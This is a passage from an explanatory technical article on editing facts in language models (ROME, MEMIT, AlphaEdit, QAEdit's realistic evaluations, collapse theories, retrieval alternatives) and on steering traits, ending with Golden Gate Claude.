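|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on both generality and locality. A version of MEND trained for this dataset scored 97.0 for generality but only 5.5 for locality. The scoring is lenient, however, because an edit counts as reliable if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. The locality test is lenient in the same way, since it only requires that the true answer for other subjects stay more probable than the new one.

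The researchers also had the edited models generate free text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model edited with ROME wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine". It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas the model edited with MEND moved Millikan to medicine too. In terms of developer control, the researchers set one answer and shaped many others, including false ones they had not chosen, such as the claim about the vaccine.

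ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change the landmark it gives for Seattle, so a developer who wants to change both has to make two edits.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. Its successor is MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It spreads each change over several layers, so that no single layer has to change much. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits them in this way:

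1. For each new fact, gradient descent finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. The difference from the present state is what the edit has to add.
2. MEMIT changes layer 3 so that it adds about a sixth of this difference, for all the facts together.
3. Because the new layer 3 alters what reaches the layers above it, MEMIT runs the model again and measures what is still missing. Layer 4 adds a fifth of that, layer 5 a quarter of the new remainder, and so on until layer 8 adds the rest.

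The change to each layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Here the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the corrections that this layer should make to their outputs. $C_0$ is the counterpart of $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones.

ROME fits the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between new and old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME's approach as an equality constraint and MEMIT's as a least-squares fit. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and would also halve the unwanted shift of (0.6, 0.8).

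The compromise made large batches possible. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent for reliability and 88.6 for generality. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 on every test, no better than choosing at random between the true answer and the false one. MEND left the model almost unchanged. But MEMIT's locality was 73.7, compared with 83.5 before any edits, so the model stopped favouring the true answer on about a tenth of the questions about similar subjects. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better to reworded prompts, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint.

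### AlphaEdit: keeping out of directions already in use

MEMIT weighs the old facts against the new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead rule out any change that would affect the old facts they want to preserve. They collect the keys of these facts in a matrix $K_0$ and work out which directions the keys don't use, known as the null space. A projection matrix $P$ then removes everything else from the change, so that

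$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The preserved keys keep exactly the same outputs, whatever $\Delta$ is.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a fact worth preserving. The only permitted changes are those that act along (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to it. If one leaves out a term that limits the size of the change, AlphaEdit gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

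This still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and now (0.6, 0.8) keeps its output. But the output for (0, 1), which ROME had not changed, becomes (0.75, 0.25). The developer could not preserve the outputs for both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), because every vector in the plane is a combination of those two keys, so no edit would be possible.

Real layers have far more directions, but the same problem arises. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, many more than a layer has dimensions, so few directions are likely to be completely unused. They therefore treat a direction as free if the sampled facts use it very little, with a cut-off of 0.01 on the relevant measure. In practice, the proof that preserved facts stay the same holds only approximately, and only for facts the sample represents.

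After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 percent for reliability and 94.2 for generality, while MEMIT scored about 65 for both. Both methods reduced locality from the unedited model's 89.5, AlphaEdit to 67.9 and MEMIT to 51.6. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures with the original code. Results on newer models were uneven. In a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, reliability was 91.7 and locality fell from 85.1 to 60.0.

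A single formula covers all three methods, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Each looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the error on the new facts and the second the error on the old ones. ROME corresponds to an unlimited weight $\lambda_1$ on the new facts, AlphaEdit to an unlimited $\lambda_2$ on the old ones, and MEMIT to something in between. Where new and old facts share directions, choosing the weights only decides which of them suffer. The damage also builds up when edits arrive over time, and sequential versions of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit eventually break down.

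### Does tracing find the right layer?

All three methods use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues tested whether this helps. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact.

Edits were not more successful when tracing showed a stronger effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

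Those percentages need careful interpretation because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored generality and locality instead, and when they used another model or other editing methods. They also tried tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing a fact. The tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

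Meng and colleagues, by contrast, had reported a close match between tracing and editing. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 15, and edits carried over to rewordings best at layer 18. The two findings can both be true, because middle layers may be good places to edit in general even though the trace of a particular fact gives no reason to choose one layer over another. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token, which is also the best token for ROME to edit.

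Later work mostly supports the sceptics on the choice of layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and Paris that traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. The sample is small, but it is some evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one place, since rewording a question shouldn't move the fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over facts, tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one model (correlation 0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33).

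Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer by trying them all. In each of three models, one fixed layer worked nearly as well for most facts as choosing the best layer for each fact. Its position depended much more on the model than on the fact. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random, but on one dataset of biographies the layer it selected in GPT-2 XL gave a reliability of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the best fixed layer. A quicker method based on gradients usually chose better layers than tracing, though often by a small margin.

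### What is left of direct control

Meng and colleagues described facts in GPT as "localized, directly-editable computations". The evidence that facts are directly editable is much stronger than the evidence that they are localized. Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success at the traced layers as confirmation that the facts were stored there, but edits work at almost any layer, so that success can't confirm where the facts are.

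Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a broader behaviour, truthfulness. An earlier study had picked the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Changing the activity of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch calculated the best possible change for 16 heads chosen at random, it often worked as well. They then tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own. Their experiment didn't involve facts or feed-forward layers, but it shows that a successful intervention at one location doesn't prove that the location is special.

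Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain why ROME works at so many layers. It would also mean that the old fact may still be in the weights. A developer who uses ROME to replace "Starmer" with "Burnham" can check that the answer has changed and test rewordings and similar questions, but can't conclude from those tests that the old answer has been deleted or that no other prompt will bring it back.

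## What happened when edited models were tested under ordinary use

Researchers usually know the right answer when they score an edited model, and many tests feed parts of that answer to the model while it responds. A person using a chatbot doesn't have the answer and just reads what the model writes. Yang and colleagues found that the editing methods they examined succeeded about 96 percent of the time in the usual tests, but only 38.5 percent of the time when one edited model had to answer questions in the ordinary way. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success across three models was about 10 percent.

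### Correcting real mistakes

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three public collections, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (the answer is Horacio Coppola). Its answers are true, unlike those in CounterFact, which tests whether editing methods can insert falsehoods. For each model, they kept only the questions it had got wrong, so every successful edit corrected a real mistake. In the first experiments, they made each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

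The tests covered six methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The methods were MEND, MEMIT, a refined version of ROME, FT-M (a simple form of fine-tuning), GRACE and WISE. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores corrections in a lookup table and applies one when the model's internal state closely resembles a stored state. WISE trains a copy of part of one layer and sends some inputs through the copy.

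The 38.5 percent figure is the average for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, did best there with 61.1 percent, ahead of ROME (58.5), MEMIT (55.2), MEND (33.3), WISE (21.6) and GRACE (1.2). Fine-tuning was level with MEMIT on Mistral-7b, and on Llama-3-8b it scored 56.0 percent to ROME's 69.1. Still, the specialised methods had much less of an advantage over fine-tuning than their published scores suggested.

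The new questions explain little of the drop. On zsRE, an older set of factual questions that most editing papers use, average reliability across the three models fell from 95.6 percent to 43.8 percent when only the way of testing changed. MEND's drop from 0.967 to 0.288 came from this comparison on Llama-2-7b-chat. On Mistral-7b its reliability fell only from 0.977 to 0.719, so a method's score on one model is a poor guide to its score on another.

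### Teacher forcing and other causes

The usual tests differ from ordinary use in four ways, and the most technical of them is teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer to a question $q$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$. For each position $j$, the test gives the model the question and all the *correct* tokens before that position, then checks whether its top choice for the next token is $a_j$:

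$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{top choice after } q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1} \text{ is } a_j\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose, in the question about the prime minister, that each name is one token. If the model starts with "Keir", the test records an error but replaces "Keir" with "Andy" before the model predicts the next word. The model can then easily guess "Burnham", and the answer scores 0.5, although a user would have read "Keir Starmer". In ordinary use the model continues from its own words, so one early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

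A teacher-forced score can be a poor measure of whether a model knows an answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to sort 2,000 zsRE questions by whether an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered them correctly. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6 percent on the questions it answered correctly and 37.6 percent on the rest. A model given the beginning of a name can often complete it without knowing the answer to the question.

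The usual tests also score only as many tokens as the right answer contains. When Yang and colleagues let edited models continue until they stopped by themselves, one answered the question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the intended "April 1st" but went on to write "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual tests would mark both answers as correct.

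The remaining differences are in the prompts and the scoring. Ordinary question-answering tests put an instruction before the question, while editing tests usually repeat the exact wording of the edit. Editing tests also give partial credit for each matching token, while ordinary tests have another language model judge the whole answer right or wrong.

To separate these effects, the researchers ran 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8b under different combinations of conditions. Their results, in percentages, are arranged below so that each row adds one condition to those above it.

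| Condition added | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual test) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A judge marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

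For FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the largest drop comes in the last row. Some of these edits arguably did work and the model merely failed to stop, which is a different fault from not knowing the answer. A developer could hide some of the surplus text by cutting answers short, but an answer that goes on to contradict itself isn't a successful correction for the user. Even before the last row, more than a fifth of ROME's edits had failed.

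These results weaken a developer's claim that it can set a chosen answer by editing the weights. They also make failures easier to foresee. Developers could have found most of them before release by asking the edited model the question in the ordinary way and reading the whole reply.

### A thousand corrections in a row

A company that maintains a model would have to correct it repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues had already seen MEND's success fall to 67 percent when they made 125 edits at once. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, then tested the final model on all of them.

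Averaged over methods and models, reliability under ordinary use was 9.3 percent, mostly because of FT-M, which kept 40.5 percent of its corrections. The other methods averaged below 3 percent. MEND scored zero, and ROME and MEMIT scored at or below 0.2 percent on every model. But FT-M also changed most unrelated answers. Its locality was 20.4 percent on Mistral-7b, 7.2 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.4 percent on Llama-3-8b. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact, but only about 2 percent of its corrections worked.

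Batching the edits didn't solve this. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, which doesn't help a developer who learns of errors over months. FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Neither method reached 30 percent on Llama-3-8b at any batch size.

A smaller experiment showed how the failure develops. The researchers divided 100 questions into five batches, edited Llama-3-8b with MEMIT one batch at a time, and retested all the earlier batches after each step. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell quickly as later batches followed. New edits also became less likely to take effect. A developer would therefore have to retest every old correction after each new one, since an unrelated edit could undo a correction made months earlier.

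### Does an edit change a belief or only a response?

A person who comes to believe that Andy Burnham is prime minister will name him when asked, agree with the statement that he is, and reject the statement that he isn't. One can ask whether an edited model behaves as consistently without deciding whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation. They used nine methods from the same family as ROME, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model then has to continue either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same sentence ending in "is not". They also negated the edit, training the model on "is not English". In every case they counted how often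 the model produced exactly the edited answer, here "English". A low score is better when the edit and the test sentence have opposite meanings.

These are MEMIT's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, for three of the four datasets:

| Edit | Test sentence | CounterFact | zsRE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 6.2 |
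| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 73.7 |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact and zsRE, the word "not" made surprisingly little difference, whether it was in the edit or in the test. The other eight methods showed much the same pattern. The researchers compare such edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a network give an answer the attacker chose. They suspect that editing finds a similar shortcut, linking a name to a word without the meaning of the sentence that connects them.

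The design of these methods partly explains the result. They change a layer's output at the last token of the subject's name, here the end of "Darrieux". The model processes text from left to right, so its state at that token can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore adds the same correction in both sentences. Later layers can still respond to "not", and on Wiki-Counterfact they apparently did, since the model gave the edited answer for only 6.2 percent of negated sentences, though edits on that dataset also succeeded less often to begin with.

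Negation alone can't settle the question, because a model might also handle "is not" badly with facts it learned in ordinary training, and because such a sentence has many acceptable continuations. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems in a second test, where they joined the original sentence to the edited answer and asked the model whether the resulting statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact statements, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the edited answer 93.4 percent of the time but judged the statement correctly only 37.3 percent of the time. On zsRE the figures were 96.5 and 48.8 percent.

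Every statement contained the edited answer, so the correct verdict was always "true". A model edited in this way could name Burnham as prime minister and, in the next message, label that statement false. In one exception, a model edited with a method called EMMET, on a dataset of facts for multi-step questions, labelled 74.1 percent of the statements correctly but gave the edited answer only 38.2 percent of the time.

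The paper also argues that precise editing and a full grasp of meaning are conflicting goals. Its experiments support this for one family of methods that change a few layers at the subject's name. They don't test fine-tuning, or systems like SERAC in which a separate model takes the text of the edit as input.

Researchers can also look for the old fact in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ren, Song and colleagues edited one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In some of their case studies, the edited model produced the right next word but then returned to the outdated fact in its reasoning. In others, it invented plausible explanations to keep its reasoning coherent. An edit that changes only the first few words is of little use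 in a model that writes several paragraphs before reaching a conclusion.

### What a correct edit would have to change

To be consistent, a model's answers would also have to reflect the consequences of an edit, which researchers call ripple effects. In the case of Burnham, answers to follow-up questions can be checked against real facts. The fact about Darrieux is invented, so its consequences are harder to establish. If English had been her mother tongue, she might have grown up in England, or in France with English-speaking parents, and the edit gives no reason to prefer either. Testers can't mark the model's answer about her childhood right or wrong until they decide what else would have been different.

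Tests of portability therefore mostly use more direct consequences of an edit, but scores are still low. Ren and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the full sequence of zsRE edits and let the model answer freely. It gave the edited answer 69.5 percent of the time, and 55.5 percent of the time when the question was reworded, but it answered only 8.6 percent of the portability questions correctly.

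The standard of correctness used to test locality has a similar problem. A common test compares the edited model's answers with reference answers written by people. But in the check of 2,000 zsRE questions, Liu and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave an answer consistent with the reference only about a third of the time. For the rest, the test can't show whether an edit destroyed the right answer, because the model never had it. When the model did know the answer, its wording matched the reference exactly in only 0.5 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit instead, much as MEND's training does.

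### A theory of collapse

Ren and colleagues also propose an explanation for why many small edits can ruin a model. They start by observing that an edit of a given size can be negligible in one part of a layer's output and enormous in another.

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct puts out a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Suppose one records this list for $n$ samples and subtracts the average. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds perpendicular directions in which the lists vary and gives each direction $k$ a singular value $\sigma_k$, which is large if they vary a lot. The normal size of the signal in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ in the same direction, the relative change is

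$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Take $n = 10{,}000$, so that $\sqrt{n} = 100$, and a shift of $c = 0.001$:

| Singular value σ | Normal signal | Relative change R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The shift is the same in both rows, but it is a thousandth of the normal signal in the strong direction and ten times the signal in the weak one. Real layers have an even wider range. In layer 10 of this model, the largest singular value was 302.6 and the smallest was about 0.0000076.

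Repeated edits make this worse if they push in the same direction, because the shifts add up. In this worst case, $R$ is $T$ times as large after $T$ edits, so 1,000 edits with $R = 0.001$ each would together equal the normal signal. If the shifts pointed randomly one way or the other, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 32 times the shift from one edit.

The theory can explain collapse only if the later layers depend on these weak directions, and a large $R$ doesn't prove that they do. The smallest singular values are also tens of millions of times smaller than the largest, which is close to the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so some of these directions may contain little more than rounding error.

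The evidence for the theory is mixed. As edits accumulated, a larger typical $R$ was correlated with lower reliability for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). But almost any quantity that grows with each edit would show such a correlation while a model is collapsing. For AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20, which could easily be chance, so the theory doesn't account for the method that lasts longest among those tested. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

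Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, based on the directions of the weight matrices instead of the layer's output. They added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions in Llama-3-8B and measured the model's general language ability. Changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced that ability, while changes to the weakest had almost no effect. One likely reason is that many inputs use the strong directions, so changing them alters the layer's output for nearly every input.

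The two accounts concern different quantities and could both be partly true. But Zhang and colleagues changed the weights deliberately and observed the result, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. They also found that after 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, a standard measure of the size of one layer's weights had grown from about 106 to 20,947. The theory of weak directions assumes small changes, so it can apply at most to the early edits in such a run.

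### Looking the fact up instead

Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with a simple retrieval system, SCR, which leaves the weights alone. SCR keeps the new facts as text, finds the ones that bear on a question, and gives them to the model along with it. The models answered freely, and another language model judged whether the meaning was right. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a sequence of zsRE edits, in percent:

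| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR's locality score of 15.5 was no lower than the unedited model's, which was already low, so SCR caused no measured loss, whereas AlphaEdit lost about half of the correct answers. SCR beat every weight-editing method on the factual tests, including those with models of 13 and 14 billion weights. When the edits were descriptions of events, which involve several people and details at once, rather than single facts, SCR again gave the best results in nearly every setting, and most weight-editing methods failed almost completely.

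The edits also affected abilities unrelated to the facts. After 100 sequential ROME edits, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems was close to zero. AlphaEdit left accuracy almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the method may suit general fine-tuning better than correcting particular facts.

Retrieval slows every answer, because the system has to search for the right text and the model has to read it. A weight edit takes longer to make but adds no delay afterwards. SCR also failed on more than half of the portability questions. Still, where a retrieval system is available, the limits of weight editing are a weak excuse for leaving an answer wrong.

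### Methods that last longer

Several newer methods stay stable for far longer than the ones in QAEdit. They differ in how they limit damage and how strictly their developers tested them.

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports the longest run among the 2026 methods, with 50,000 sequential zsRE edits on Llama-3.1-8B. Reliability, generality and locality all stayed above 0.89. On the same questions, AlphaEdit's overall score dropped from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.10 after 5,000. HoReN avoids collapse by leaving the model's weights frozen and storing each edit as an entry in a table attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, taken from the model's internal state for the edited question, and a value to add to the layer's output.

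The hard part is finding the right entry for a reworded question. HoReN compares only the direction of the internal state, whereas GRACE, which has a similar table, also compares its length. Ignoring length raised generality after 1,000 edits from 0.07 to 0.33. HoReN also moves the state slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles before choosing one, which raised generality further, to 0.93. The table grows by about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits, or roughly 200 million for the full run. Locality was lower, between 0.63 and 0.68, on a dataset where the unrelated questions concern the same subjects as the edits.

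Other methods still change the weights. Zhang and colleagues developed one of these, REVIVE, from their account of collapse. It takes the change that a method such as MEMIT calculates and removes every part that involves the strongest directions of the original weights. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's reliability score was 0.08 percent without REVIVE and 83.5 percent with it. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of about 86 percent of their performance on general language tasks. The longest runs had about 20,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not use the newer, stricter tests.

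GEDIT, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, also shields heavily used directions, but adjusts the remaining protection to each edit. Methods like MEMIT make only part of the requested correction $r$ to a layer's output. For a single edit, the part they make is

$$\frac{E}{1+E}\,r,$$

where $E$, the "editability", is larger if the edited fact lies in directions that few other facts use, and smaller if the protection of old facts is stronger. In the two-dimensional example of MEMIT, $E$ was 1, so the output moved only halfway. With a fixed level of protection, some edits fail and others do needless damage. GEDIT chooses the level separately for each edit to give $E$ a set value. If that value is 2, the layer always makes two thirds of the correction.

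Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to models with up to 8 billion weights, in batches of 1, 20 and 200 and in three different orders. GEDIT remained stable throughout, but AlphaEdit collapsed completely on Llama 3 when the CounterFact edits were made one at a time. The study counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. This is stricter than checking whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one, but it doesn't assess the text the model writes.

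| Method | Longest run | Where the edits go | How realistic the test was |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoReN | 50,000 | A table outside the weights | The model continued from its own words, but the test cut the output at the length of the right answer and gave partial credit |
| REVIVE | 20,000 | The weights | Older standard tests |
| GEDIT | 10,000 | The weights | The new answer had to be the top prediction |

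None of the three long runs met all of QAEdit's conditions for ordinary use. The missing conditions could change the results considerably, since ROME's score fell by 23 percentage points when the model's output was allowed to end on its own. HoReN also treats its edits as independent and leaves reasoning that combines several of them to future work. The long runs show that the most dramatic form of collapse is avoidable, but they are weak evidence that the corrections would satisfy a user.

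Plain fine-tuning may also have been underrated. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier comparisons used it badly, by training on one fact until the model had learned it and then moving on to the next. Ordinary training goes through all the examples many times in small mixed batches. The paper reports that restoring this order, and choosing better which weights to train, allowed 100,000 edits, and edits to models with up to 72 billion weights, without a loss of general abilities. The method needs a collection of edits to cycle through, so it is more like a periodic update than an immediate response to a complaint.

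Stricter testing has begun to spread. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows the QAEdit rules in most of its language-model experiments: the edited model writes until it stops or reaches 40 tokens, and another model judges the result. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores both with teacher forcing and with the model continuing from its own words, so readers can compare them.

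Performance can also decline after far fewer edits when the test is more demanding. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE, a method for editing several facts about the same subject, and tests whether the edited models can use the new facts when following instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3 percent after 20 sequential edits to 59.2 percent after 40. A claim that a method "scales to 50,000 edits" therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

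Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. HoReN's 10,000-edit runs used models with up to 32 billion, and only the fine-tuning study reached 72 billion. Anyone can download the weights of all these models, which is why outside researchers could edit them. The results don't show how well the methods would work on the largest commercial models, or whether any company uses them on those models.

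## Golden Gate Claude and persona vectors: changing a trait instead of a fact

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into most conversations. Anthropic created this fixation through steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs, rather than by correcting a fact or editing the weights. Researchers have since steered traits that matter more in practice, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong.

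When the British prime minister changes, a developer can write in the new answer, "Andy Burnham", but a trait has no single correct answer to write in. A less sycophantic model should still praise good work, so the developer has to decide how much praise is right and in which situations. The scope of the change includes almost any request for an opinion.

Researchers therefore score a trait over many replies. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts how many initially correct answers a model abandons when a user challenges them. In one example, a model agreed that Stegosaurus lived in the Triassic period, but after steering it gave the right answer, the Late Jurassic. For a trait, reliability means that the average score moves in the intended direction. Nearly every reply may change a little, so locality can't require all other outputs to stay the same. Researchers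 instead check whether the text remains coherent and the model keeps its other abilities.

### Finding the bridge with a sparse autoencoder

To steer a model towards a subject, a developer needs to know how the model represents that subject. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's states. They also assumed that a model can represent more concepts than its states have dimensions, because many directions are nearly at right angles to each other. They looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each state from a small number of parts.

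The autoencoder has two layers. The first turns a state $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_i(x)$, most of them zero and none negative. Each number is the activation of one feature. The second layer multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds everything up, along with a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

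The first term is the error in the rebuilt state, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose that $b$ is zero, the state is (1.2, 1.6), and three directions are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 1.2 of the first and 1.6 of the second, with a penalty of $2.8\lambda$. It could also rebuild the state equally well using 2 of the third, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. Training favours the smaller penalty, so if many texts about bridges produce states along (0.6, 0.8), that direction tends to become a feature. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean, and the researchers work that out afterwards from the texts that activate them.

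Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on internal states from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the states rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest autoencoder. A developer who wants to change a particular trait therefore can't assume that an autoencoder will have a matching feature.

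One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in both text and pictures, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. This showed that the feature could detect the bridge. To test whether it also influenced what the model wrote, the researchers had to change the feature.

### Holding the feature high

They did this by clamping, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. If the rest of the state stays as it was, the new state is

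$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i.$$

In the paper's experiment, $c$ was ten times the highest activation the researchers had observed for the bridge feature. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the bridge feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and never normally exceeds 2, so that $c$ is 20. The bridge state (1.2, 1.6) becomes (12, 16). A state from another conversation, (1, 0), in which the feature is inactive, becomes (13, 16). The cosine similarity of the two states rises from 0.6 to above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Real states have many more dimensions, and Golden Gate Claude still responded to what users asked, but the clamp pushed every conversation towards the bridge in the same way.

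Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and it described the bridge when asked what it imagined it looked like. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The demonstration was online for 24 hours.

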